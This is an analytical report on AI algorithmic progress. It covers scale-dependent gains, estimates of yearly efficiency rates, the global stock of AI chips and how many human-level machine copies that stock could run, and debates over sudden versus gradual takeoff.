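A scale-dependent improvement can make algorithms seem to advance when nobody has discovered anything. Suppose researchers had stopped inventing after the transformer and just trained larger transformers every year. Each new model would show a bigger gain over an LSTM than the last, although the algorithm was the same.

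For mixture-of-experts transformers whose training compute grows at the historical rate, Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the gain over LSTMs rises by about 63% a year. The gain over dense transformers stays at a factor of 2, so the same models show no progress when measured against that baseline.

A forecaster who knows that algorithms have improved threefold a year therefore doesn't know how much they would have improved on unchanged hardware. They could have improved much less, since part of the threefold gain came from using old discoveries on new hardware.

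### Evidence from other improvements

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) also divide improvements into those that depend on compute and those that don't. They tested several by training versions of GPT-2 at two sizes.

| Component | Gain with 50 million parameters | Gain with 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Rotary encoding of word positions | 1.87 | 1.35 |
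| Layer normalisation, which steadies the network's internal numbers | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Both, plus a faster way of computing attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention, which shrinks the key-value cache | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention, which compares each token with only some earlier ones | 0.52 | 0.96 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify the first three rows as independent of compute and the last two as dependent on it. The results only partly support this classification. The combined gain in the third row fell by almost half when the model doubled in size, so it also depends on scale, but in the opposite direction. The two attention methods did less harm in the larger model, but neither had a gain above 1.

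The numbers for sparse attention are also inconsistent. The larger model reached a lower loss with it than without it, which should mean a gain above 1 by the paper's definition. Each run lasted only 50,000 steps, while a full run takes about 600,000. These tests are weak evidence about what happens at a million times the scale.

Sanderson and colleagues also estimated gains from published results. The largest came from methods they consider compute-dependent: a factor of 20 to 50 for the transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture-of-experts models, compared with about 1.7 each for rotary encoding and layer normalisation. If that pattern is general, small computers would not get the largest gains.

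Mixture-of-experts models may be another scale-dependent improvement. Gundlach and colleagues counted them as a constant gain of 2, based on earlier papers. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two other papers with larger estimated gains, one of 7 at 10^22 FLOP and the other of 20 at 10^20 FLOP. The estimates are inconsistent, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but in both papers the gain increases with compute.

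Some kinds of training may not work below a certain scale. Developers now train language models on problems with checkable answers and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. If a model never solves a problem, they have nothing to reinforce. Forethought thinks this method probably depends on scale, but says that nobody has measured how the gain from it changes with compute.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

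Most forecasts use a yearly rate of progress instead of a function. The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others, mostly at Epoch AI. Using language models from 2012 to 2023, they found that the training compute needed for a given loss fell almost threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over a decade. Epoch AI later gave a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 64-fold for the yearly rate.

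The study fitted a formula to data on published models, assuming that the quality of algorithms depended only on the year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, objects that some companies have better algorithms than others at any given time, and that this affects how much data they use. A company with excellent algorithms might use only a modest amount of data because its model is already the best. Small data sets then look surprisingly effective and large ones nearly useless, so the formula attributes progress to the passing of time when it came from using more data.

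There is some evidence that the 2024 study's estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress is too high. In controlled experiments, where the algorithm stays the same, the exponent that describes how loss falls with more data is about 0.37. The study's estimate of that exponent was about 0.04. Calculating the rate of progress involves dividing by this exponent, so the estimated rate could be about nine times too high. Because the rate is logarithmic, a true rate nine times lower would mean a yearly improvement of about 13% instead of threefold.

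Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. The bias could go the other way if the companies with the best algorithms also have the most data. In a simulation with true progress of 45% a year, a moderate correlation between data and algorithm quality produced an estimate of either 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation.

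Another method avoids such formulas. Researchers choose a level of performance, find the models that reached it with the least compute at each date, and draw a line through them. The result depends heavily on the level they choose. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) reports that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every 0.67 months. The second rate implies a more than 200,000-fold improvement a year, which is not a sound basis for extrapolation.

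The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) applied this method to language models released between 2023 and 2025. The median improvement across performance levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement was about 60-fold. The author's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

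"Catch-up" here means reaching a level that an earlier model has already reached. This can be much easier than reaching it first, because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. One early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the original model's performance with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train the original. Distillation can bring an ability to smaller computers only after another model has it.

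In February 2026 Anson Ho reviewed the evidence in a newsletter for Epoch AI and guessed that the compute needed for a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. His guess covers all stages of training, while the 2024 study covered only pretraining. Ho stressed that the data were unreliable. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from those two models alone would give a fivefold improvement every month, or about 244 million-fold (5^12) a year.

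Measuring ability on a wider scale can reduce such noise. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined the results of 179 models on 38 tests into a single score for each model, which allowed comparisons between models that had never taken the same test. Epoch AI lists the resulting rate as sixfold a year by the main method and 20-fold by another.

Ho also doubted that algorithms alone could explain a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, should be about a million times as efficient. But the two models have broadly similar designs, and the known differences don't seem to add up to that much.

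Byrnes (2026) is more sceptical. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he estimates that, apart from the transformer itself and well-chosen settings for it, better learning algorithms have given less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts other progress separately, such as better data, longer contexts and software that keeps chips busier. Gains from such software are limited, because a chip can't be busy more than 100% of the time.

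He also suspects that some high estimates count hardware twice. One high estimate came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. Suppose a company keeps its chips 60% busy, then buys more, and slow connections reduce this to 40%. If its engineers get back to 60%, the company might record a 1.5-fold gain from better algorithms. An outsider would see only that the company had more chips and used them as well as before, so the outsider's measure of hardware growth would already include that gain.

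As a check, Byrnes divided up the 600-fold fall in the cost of training GPT-2. He suggested 6-fold from cheaper hardware, 5-fold from learning algorithms, 2.5-fold from keeping the chips busy and 8-fold from data. He chose these factors so that they would multiply to 600, and he says he wrote the post quickly and has no experience training language models. Gundlach's blog post, which divided up the similar fall in training time on fixed hardware, attributed about 30-fold to better methods.

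The estimates cover different things, which explains part of the disagreement.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes | Learning algorithms since 2018, without the transformer | 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at 10^16 FLOP | Pretraining, about 2012 to 2023 | 1.3-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues, at each year's scale | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 2.1-fold |
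| The 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012 to 2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mostly pretraining, measured by test scores | 6-fold |
| Epoch AI, February 2026 | All training, including better data | 10-fold |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023 to 2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Over five years, an improvement of 1.3-fold a year compounds to about 4-fold, and tenfold a year compounds to 100,000-fold. The lower estimates are more relevant to what new algorithms would do for unchanged hardware, because the higher ones include gains from growing training runs, distillation from larger models, and data that companies chose to suit the tests.

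### How much of the progress came from data

Several researchers think that better training data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argued this in 2025, noting that AI companies spend billions of dollars on data and have replaced raw web pages with filtered and machine-written text.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the idea directly by taking one published model design and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, training models on different combinations, and comparing their scores on ten fairly easy tests. With 10^19 FLOP, the 2025 data gave a gain of 12.0 over the 2019 data, while the 2025 design gave a gain of 3.7 over the 2019 design (GPT-2's).

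Patel and Han conclude that improvements in data and design are mostly independent, because adding their separate effects explains 88% of the variation in scores. But using the 2025 data and design together improved efficiency by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains would give 44-fold. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined components, so the gains may overlap more than Patel and Han conclude.

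Data selection may help small computers more than large ones. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity and must learn from carefully chosen text, while a large one can also learn from mediocre text. Very strict filtering can even hurt a large model by leaving so little text that it must be trained on the same pages dozens of times. Forethought cites a paper that found that the benefit of filtering shrinks as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all.

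Many improvements in model design may instead help large training runs more than small ones. Patel and Han think these improvements were valuable mainly because they made huge training runs possible, by preventing failures that never occur in small runs. An experiment at 10^19 FLOP would miss most of this benefit.

Data also helps explain why, as Ho notes, models became more capable in 2025 although training compute hadn't grown much. This improvement would be surprising if most progress came from using scale-dependent algorithms in ever larger training runs.

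A newly discovered algorithm that learns from text can use the better text collections immediately, even on modest hardware. If the new algorithm learns in some other way, as Byrnes expects of brain-like AI, years of work on selecting text may be of no use to it. The yearly rates in the table would then be a poor guide to how quickly people could make it more efficient.

### Better algorithms on a fixed amount of hardware

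In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms eventually stop helping unless training compute also grows. The usual model multiplies the quality of the algorithms, A, by the training compute, T:

capability = A × T

In this model, doubling A is always as good as doubling T. The extreme version is:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here, better algorithms help only while A is smaller than T. The table shows both models in arbitrary units, with training compute fixed at 100.

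| Quality of algorithms | Capability in the usual model | Capability in the extreme model |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

In the extreme model, a computer with compute T of 100 can't exceed a capability of T^2, or 10,000, however good the algorithms become. If the owner then doubles the compute to 200, capability jumps to 40,000, because the algorithms were already good enough to reach the higher limit. Under this model, a breakthrough might look disappointing at first and show its value only as people built larger clusters.

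The real history is less extreme. Gundlach and colleagues' power laws have no ceiling of this kind, and a decade of new algorithms still gave a gain of about 20 times at 10^16 FLOP. But the researchers who developed those algorithms expected to have more compute every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that they may have found methods that suit large scales because they were looking for such methods. If compute stopped growing, researchers would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as some academic groups already do.

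Ho thinks large gains without more compute are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them. The race to train the smallest GPT-2 model is evidence against this, because its contributors made training about 400 times faster in two and a half years without using more chips. Some of the speedup came from tricks specific to those chips. Even so, progress was much faster than the 1.3-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply for small budgets, so those figures may partly reflect how little effort people put into small models.

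According to Forethought, scale dependence could make a breakthrough on fixed hardware either less likely or more likely. Part of past progress came from growing compute, so progress without that growth should be slower than the usual rates suggest. But if each level of compute makes new algorithms worth using, past progress is also a poor guide to what is possible at today's scale. Researchers with enough compute for training runs of 10^27 FLOP could find methods that were useless at 10^22, and with 10^32 they might find many more.

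An algorithm discovered later can also have a larger immediate effect. According to Gundlach and colleagues' curves, the transformer's gain over the LSTM was about 77 at the scale of 2017, when it appeared. If it had been invented only now, the curves suggest a gain in the tens of thousands at Grok 4's training compute, although this extrapolates them by nearly ten orders of magnitude. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM today. If the missing algorithm is scale-dependent, every year of chip-making before its discovery increases its gain for the owners of the largest clusters, while someone with a single graphics card gets only the gain available at that card's scale.

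## How many human-level machines could existing chips run?

Researchers know the world's stock of chips to within a factor of about two, but their estimates of how much compute one human-level machine would need differ by a factor of a thousand or more. An algorithm whose gains grow with compute would most benefit whoever has the most chips, and the largest owners have far more than they had a year ago.

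### The stock of AI chips

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. The estimate covers dedicated AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, and excludes gaming cards.

The stock has roughly doubled since then. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, up from about 12 million by the middle of that year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that total computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, which implies about 31 million by mid-2026. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024. If that continued, total sales would have passed 39 million by the end of September.

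Chips can't be used until someone installs them and connects them to enough electricity, and Epoch AI considers delays of one or two quarters between sale and use. With those delays, between 31 and 39 million H100-equivalents were running in December 2026. A cautious round figure is 30 million, or 3 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* compares chips by their peak speed with 8-bit numbers. An H100 does about 2 × 10^15 of these operations a second. Most AI chips, including the H100, run about half as fast at 16 bits, so 10^15 FLOP/s per H100-equivalent is still about right at that precision. If the algorithm worked with 8-bit numbers, the same chips could run about twice as many copies.

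Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of this hardware at the end of 2025. Google alone had about a quarter, mostly chips of its own design. Customs records summarised in Epoch AI's *AI chips* suggest that 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

The chips also sit in many separate buildings. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has 1.5 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. That is about a twentieth of the stock. Carlsmith gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s would be needed. One copy that needed 10^21 FLOP/s would take up most of Colossus 2, even at peak speed. A copy that needed ten times as much would have to run across several sites, and few algorithms could work despite the slow links between them.

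### Copies at peak speed and at working speed

The table divides the stock by three of the brain-based figures: Byrnes's estimate, Carlsmith's best guess and the top of Carlsmith's main range. The first column of results uses January's count of 15 million H100-equivalents, and the others use 30 million.

| FLOP/s per copy | 15 million, at peak | 30 million, at peak | 30 million, at 30% of peak | 30 million, at 5% of peak |
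|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 150 million | 300 million | 90 million | 15 million |
| 10^15 | 15 million | 30 million | 9 million | 1.5 million |
| 10^17 | 150,000 | 300,000 | 90,000 | 15,000 |

Epoch AI assumed the range of 5% to 30% in October 2025 for chips that run language models. Chips can exceed that range on some work. In Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla fitted a model of chip performance to 111 benchmark runs and found that chips reached about 65% of their rated speed when arithmetic was the limit, but only 30% of their rated bandwidth when memory was the limit.

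Even 5% utilization could be too high an estimate for human-level machines. If every copy changed its own weights as it learned from experience, a chip would have to read a separate set of weights for each copy. It might then use less than 1% of its arithmetic capacity, as an H100 does when serving a single user. At 1%, the existing stock of chips would run 300,000 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each.

Memory also limits the number of copies. An H100 has 80 GB, and Nvidia's newer GB200 has about 74 GB for each H100-equivalent of speed, so 30 million H100-equivalents have roughly 2.4 billion GB. If each copy needed its own 100 GB, Byrnes's upper limit for what a brain stores, the chips could hold 24 million copies, though their computing speed alone would allow 300 million. If each copy needed one byte for each of 10^14 synapses, only 24,000 would fit, however few operations the algorithm used. The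 chips could run even fewer detailed brain emulations. The event-driven kind would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100s each, so the chips could run between 750 and 3,000 of them.

A copy could work all 168 hours of the week, so it would do the work of about four full-time employees. Nine million copies would then match about 38 million people, or 1% of the world's workers. Even 90,000 copies would be a large workforce in some fields. For example, Epoch AI guessed in 2025 that the leading AI laboratories together had on the order of 10,000 employees.

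Uncertainty about the algorithm matters more than growth in the stock of chips. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by a factor of a thousand, and capacity growing 2.6-fold a year would take about seven years to increase that much. Growth may be faster for algorithms that depend heavily on memory. Epoch AI found that the capacity to run AI agents, which read long texts and take many steps, grew 4.6-fold in the year when plain computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference came from newer chips, which have improved more for this kind of work than their arithmetic speeds suggest.

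### Epoch AI's count of digital workers

One can also estimate the number of copies from what AI systems produce. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy on the tasks its model GPT-5 could do. It divided the number of tokens GPT-5 produced in a day by the number a person gets through in a working day.

OpenAI seemed to have about 480,000 H100-equivalents for running its models, enough for about 10^25 FLOP a day at realistic utilisation. GPT-5 probably needed between 10^11 and 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token, though OpenAI had not published its size. Those figures give 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Usage data suggested a total near the lower end. ChatGPT handled about 4 billion messages a day, at a guessed 4,000 tokens each. Adding a smaller amount of use by other companies' software brought the total to about 20 trillion tokens. Epoch AI combined the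 two approaches and estimated a median of 19 trillion.

It is harder to estimate how many tokens equal a day of human work. Epoch AI used a figure of about 380 words a minute for human thought, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion by 240,000 gives 80 million workers, assuming that one GPT-5 token is equal to one token of human thought. In METR's tests, however, GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a software task that took a person an hour. At that rate, it needed 800,000 to 8 million tokens for a day's work, which gives OpenAI between 2.4 million and 24 million digital workers.

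Combining both conversions gave a median of 7 million, with a 90% range from 400,000 to about 300 million.

Epoch AI also tried the brain-based method on the same hardware. At 10^15 FLOP/s per worker, 10^25 FLOP a day is enough for only about 100,000 workers. Epoch AI described this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times as large. Part of the gap comes from working hours, because the brain-based count is for workers running day and night, while the token count is for workers on an eight-hour day. If both use eight-hour days, the brain-based method gives about 350,000 workers, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20.

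The rest of the gap comes from how much computation a second of thought takes. Suppose a person thinks at 380 words a minute, or about eight tokens a second. GPT-5 could match that pace with roughly 10^12 to 5 × 10^12 FLOP/s, hundreds of times less than the brain-based figure. With the larger token counts from METR's tests, GPT-5 needed between 3 × 10^12 and 1.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s to keep up with a programmer.

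GPT-5 could do some skilled work with less computing than Carlsmith's best guess for a brain, 10^15 FLOP/s. This is good evidence that such work requires less than that, but much weaker evidence about what a human-level machine would require. The token method includes only tasks that GPT-5 could already do, and these may be the ones that suit algorithms that need little computing, as chess does. The brain-based method covers everything a person can do, but it depends on a count of synapses and spikes, and nobody has written the program it describes.

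Estimates for the whole stock differ about twentyfold depending on the method. If each worker needed as little computing power as GPT-5 did on OpenAI's chips, all 30 million H100-equivalents could run about 440 million workers. The brain-based method, with the same utilisation and an eight-hour day, gives about 22 million.

### How much each worker has to remember

Both methods assume that a worker needs a fixed amount of computation per second, but with current language models the amount depends on how much text the model has to keep available. Emberson and Sevilla calculated how fast Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could run Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model with a trillion parameters. By the end of 2025 Nvidia had sold 3.4 million of these chips, which made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power. The last column shows their results divided by 35 tokens a second, the slowest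 speed they thought users would accept.

| Tokens read for every 1,000 written | Tokens written per second | Conversations at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

The model and chips are the same in every row, but the number of conversations falls fortyfold as the conversations get longer. Even 128,000 tokens is only about half a working day for a person, at 240,000 tokens a day, and most skilled jobs require people to remember things for years. A human-level machine that kept its memories the way current language models keep a conversation would therefore need far more hardware than the bottom row suggests. One that learned by adjusting its weights could avoid this, but would then lose the hardware savings from sharing weights between copies.

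### Are the chips free?

Nearly all these chips are already in use, and in 2026 there weren't enough of them. Emberson and Sevilla estimated that the number of tokens people wanted at current prices was growing about tenfold a year, while the number that chips could supply was growing 3.4-fold. Even at the newer figure of 4.6-fold for agents, supply would grow less than half as fast as demand.

They roughly estimate current demand at 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second, partly by assuming that every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as staff at Meta or Apple. But prices moved in the direction they expected. By May, the hourly cost of renting a graphics chip had risen about 30% in the year, and Anthropic had cut its customers' quotas at busy times.

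Chip makers can't quickly end such a shortage. In May 2026, *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, concluded that chip production had become a "binding constraint" on new AI data centers, since factories take years to build. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the component in shortest supply at the end of 2025 was perhaps the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Anyone who discovered the missing algorithm would at first have to take chips from other uses.

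Whoever makes the breakthrough might already control many chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates chip use at the five best-equipped American laboratories in December 2025.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3 to 2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0 to 2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8 to 1.7 million |
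| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6 to 1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55 to 0.7 million |

The total is 6.1 million, or 38% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that were probably operating at the time. The rest had many other uses, such as choosing advertisements and videos for Meta's and Google's users, running open-weight models and serving smaller AI companies.

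In 2025, OpenAI split its computing power about equally between serving customers and research, including training. If it had found an algorithm that needed 10^15 FLOP/s per copy, its research chips alone could have run about 260,000 copies at 30% utilisation. It could have started them as soon as the software was ready and kept serving all its customers, but its other research would have stopped.

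A laboratory needs a contract to use someone else's chips, and many cloud customers have reserved theirs for years ahead. A laboratory with enough money can buy out those reservations. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 from its competitor xAI, now SpaceXAI. Epoch AI reports a price of up to $15 billion a year. The deal shows that a laboratory can get a very large number of working chips from another laboratory without anyone building a new data center.

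The number of owners who would agree to switch depends on how much computing a copy needs. An H100 rents for about $3 an hour. If a copy needs 10^15 FLOP/s and the chips run at 30% utilisation, it would require a little over three H100s and cost about $10 an hour. A software engineer may cost $50 to $100 an hour, so a company running such copies could outbid most of the chips' current users. If a copy needs 10^17 FLOP/s, it would cost about $1,000 an hour. Few employers would pay that for ordinary work, so most chips would keep their current uses.

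Some chips would also need new software, because Google's and Amazon's don't run programs written for Nvidia's. An algorithm that suited one design might run badly on another. Engineers have already done most of this work for ordinary neural networks, so Anthropic can use chips from all three companies. Adapting a very different algorithm could take longer.

There could be a hardware overhang despite the shortage. People have filled the chips with the most valuable work current software can do, and would have reason to replace much of it if something more valuable came along. But the lower-value uses would go first, so after a quick start on the discoverer's own chips, the number of copies would probably rise over months as contracts ended or changed hands.

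### How soon do new abilities reach a single gaming card?

None of these counts include gaming cards. They would work poorly in a large cluster because each has little memory and home internet connections are slow. But if a human-level machine fits on one card, as Byrnes expects, millions of people could run one without renting hardware.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models that could fit on one top gaming card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, matched the best models of any size from 6 to 12 months earlier. The comparison used test scores, which probably overstate small models' abilities. Developers can train small models to do well on the kinds of questions in tests, but these models can store less of the knowledge that tests don't cover.

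More recent measurements cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (June 2026) reports that the best of them trailed the best closed models by four months, slightly more than in October 2025. A separate comparison in October 2026 found a gap of six to seven months on cybersecurity tasks. Models that fit on a single card should trail by at least as long, since most of the best open models are far too big for one. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 500 GB at 4 bits per weight, and an RTX 5090 has 32 GB, so 16 cards would be needed just to hold the model.

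The short delay partly supports Byrnes's claim, because abilities that first appeared in a data center soon ran on a card that people already owned. Byrnes allowed about three years for this after the discovery of a human-level algorithm, which looks generous by comparison. But small models often get their abilities through distillation from larger ones, and the record covers only abilities that did shrink enough to fit. It doesn't show that the ability to do a whole job would fit in 32 GB.

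### What the chips already run

Existing chips already run systems that do some intellectual work at the level of leading experts. The Claude model that found the core of Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm wrote 14 million tokens to do it. At the 35 tokens a second that users expect, one copy would take less than five days to write that much. By Epoch AI's figure for human thinking speed, those tokens amount to about 58 working days of human thought.

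This kind of use is not rare. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged help from AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

The same models still fall short at more ordinary work. In November, Epoch AI published the results of a trial in which Kelly Hong gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Existing chips therefore don't yet run any human-level machines, though they run huge numbers of systems that outperform most people at particular tasks.

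More chips per copy might close some of that gap, since models often do better when they can spend longer on a problem, but they wouldn't close all of it. Epoch AI noted in its 2025 estimate of digital workers that people could do many tasks that AI systems couldn't do however much compute they ran on. The models hadn't learned to do those tasks or weren't able to learn them, so more chips would only have run more copies that failed.

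## What would a breakthrough change if the chips already exist?

If someone found the missing algorithm tomorrow, the installed chips could probably run between tens of thousands and hundreds of millions of copies of it. People who agree about the chips still disagree about what would happen next. Some expect a small group to turn an obscure prototype into a superhuman machine before most people have heard of the method. Others expect the first versions to be weak and expensive, and to improve about as fast as their owners can add chips.

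### The argument for a sudden change

In 2010 Shulman and Sandberg argued that if software is the bottleneck, human-level machines will arrive late and abruptly. *Why early singularities are softer* gives their reason for suspecting that software is the bottleneck. Hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and 20 times as many people worked in computer science, but machine intelligence had not improved nearly as much. Sandberg explained this by arguing that the necessary inventions have to come one after another. Ten thousand people working for a year probably can't do what a thousand do in ten years, because researchers can't plan the next experiment until they have the results of the last.

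Neural networks have since weakened that explanation, because much of their progress came from using more chips. But Byrnes (2025) makes a similar argument in *Foom & Doom 1* about an algorithm that nobody has found yet. He doesn't expect language models to lead to superhuman AI at all. His argument has four premises:

1. The human brain uses a learning algorithm that is far more efficient than those of language models.
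2. Until people have nearly all of that algorithm, their versions of it will do nothing impressive that language models can't already do.
3. Once a version does, 0 to 30 person-years of work will be enough to make it better than people at almost everything.
4. Training and running it will take very little computing.

If all four are true, the change from "seemingly irrelevant" to superhuman takes two years at most. Byrnes thinks it could even happen within a single training run.

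His evidence for an undiscovered algorithm is the cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain fit in a small genome, and humans invented farming, science and rockets without any change to the brain's design. Nobody knows how the cortex works, despite decades of research.

The claim about 0 to 30 person-years is much bolder. The scenario *AI 2027*, which also describes rapid progress, allows for millions of person-years over the same range. Byrnes thinks language models are a misleading guide because they get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful early but may limit them to what people already know. He compares the new algorithm to AlphaZero, a program that started from nothing and learned Go and other games by playing against itself. The method that brought it to the level of a skilled person then took it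 well beyond that level with little extra work.

Byrnes expects one gaming card to be enough for training as well as running, and expects training to take a couple of weeks. By his own figures, training that quickly would take hundreds of cards, but the premise about computing doesn't depend on his low estimate. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, 20 years of learning comes to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, an eighth of what it took to train Grok 4. The premise does assume that the new algorithm would learn from about as much experience as a person does.

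### The argument for a gradual one

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated these questions with Yudkowsky on a blog, and MIRI published the debate as a book in 2013. Yudkowsky thought a few deep insights could let one small project get far ahead of everyone else. Hanson expected powerful AI to come from many modest improvements by groups that copy and trade with each other, so that no project could get far ahead. Language models have developed more as Hanson expected, with large budgets, huge collections of text and many small improvements.

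A critic in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 1* applies a similar argument to algorithms unlike those of language models:

1. People will build an inefficient version of the new algorithm before they build an efficient one.
2. With enough chips, the inefficient version will already be useful.
3. Making it efficient will take a long time and many experiments.

So the first useful systems will run on big clusters. The critic expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research on such a cluster more than a year before anyone can train a superhuman machine on a gaming card. People might also combine an early version with a language model, which would make its arrival less abrupt.

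Another reader argued that early versions would be useful because evolution works by small steps, each of which has to help the animal, so the brain's algorithm must consist of many individually useful parts. A third reader replied that people who copy a finished machine don't have to follow the order in which it developed. Steam engines improved step by step, but someone who rebuilds a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in place. Byrnes accepts that early versions will be worse than later ones, but thinks they will be too poor to interest anyone. A part of the brain that helped a rat might be useless to a company that already has language models.

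The critic also used Go to estimate how much more computing a program needs to go from a skilled person's level to a strongly superhuman one. Judging by AlphaZero, ten times as much computing improved a program by 2 to 4 standard deviations of human ability. Going from 2 standard deviations above the median player to about 7.5 would then take 30 to 300 times as much computing. For AI in general, the critic expects only about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase, at least near the level of the best people. If that rate held over the whole range, the same improvement would take almost 40,000 times as much computing.

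With existing chips, even a slow climb would look sudden if it started from an efficient algorithm. Byrnes's figures imply that training a human-level machine takes about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Colossus 2 could do 40,000 times that, or about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, in about six weeks. But the critic imagines a first version that needs 1,000 times as much computing as a human lifetime of learning. The climb from there would take Colossus 2 more than a century, so people would have to improve the algorithm or build far more chips.

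The two sides disagree less about timing than their arguments suggest. The critic expects the transition to take between six months and a few years, with some chance of a decade. They disagree more about whether anyone outside the project would have warning. Byrnes expects the new systems to become superhuman before their developers have released a product.

### Can more researchers make up for a shortage of chips?

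Once machines can do AI research, they can look for better algorithms themselves. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a runaway version of this process in which all the gains come from software on existing hardware, so nobody has to wait for chip factories. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) estimates a 60% probability that such a process would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and a 20% probability that it would fit in more than ten.

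The main objection is that research needs chips as well as ideas. If a company suddenly had a million extra researchers but no more chips, most of them might spend their time waiting to run experiments. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose a company's chips and research labour count equally, and both start at 1. With labour L and chips K, the usual formula is:

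research effort = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

If σ is 1 or more, extra labour can increase research effort without limit. If σ is less than 1, there is a ceiling, which is 2^(−1/ρ) when the chips stay fixed.

| Elasticity σ | Largest possible speed-up from unlimited labour |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | No limit |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
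| Close to 0 | Almost none |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* calculates that if σ is 0.83, progress could reach at most about 30 times its current pace. That limit would rule out endless acceleration but still allow ten years of progress in four months.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how the mix of staff and chips at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. If companies respond to cheaper computing by using much more of it per employee, computing and staff are probably good substitutes.

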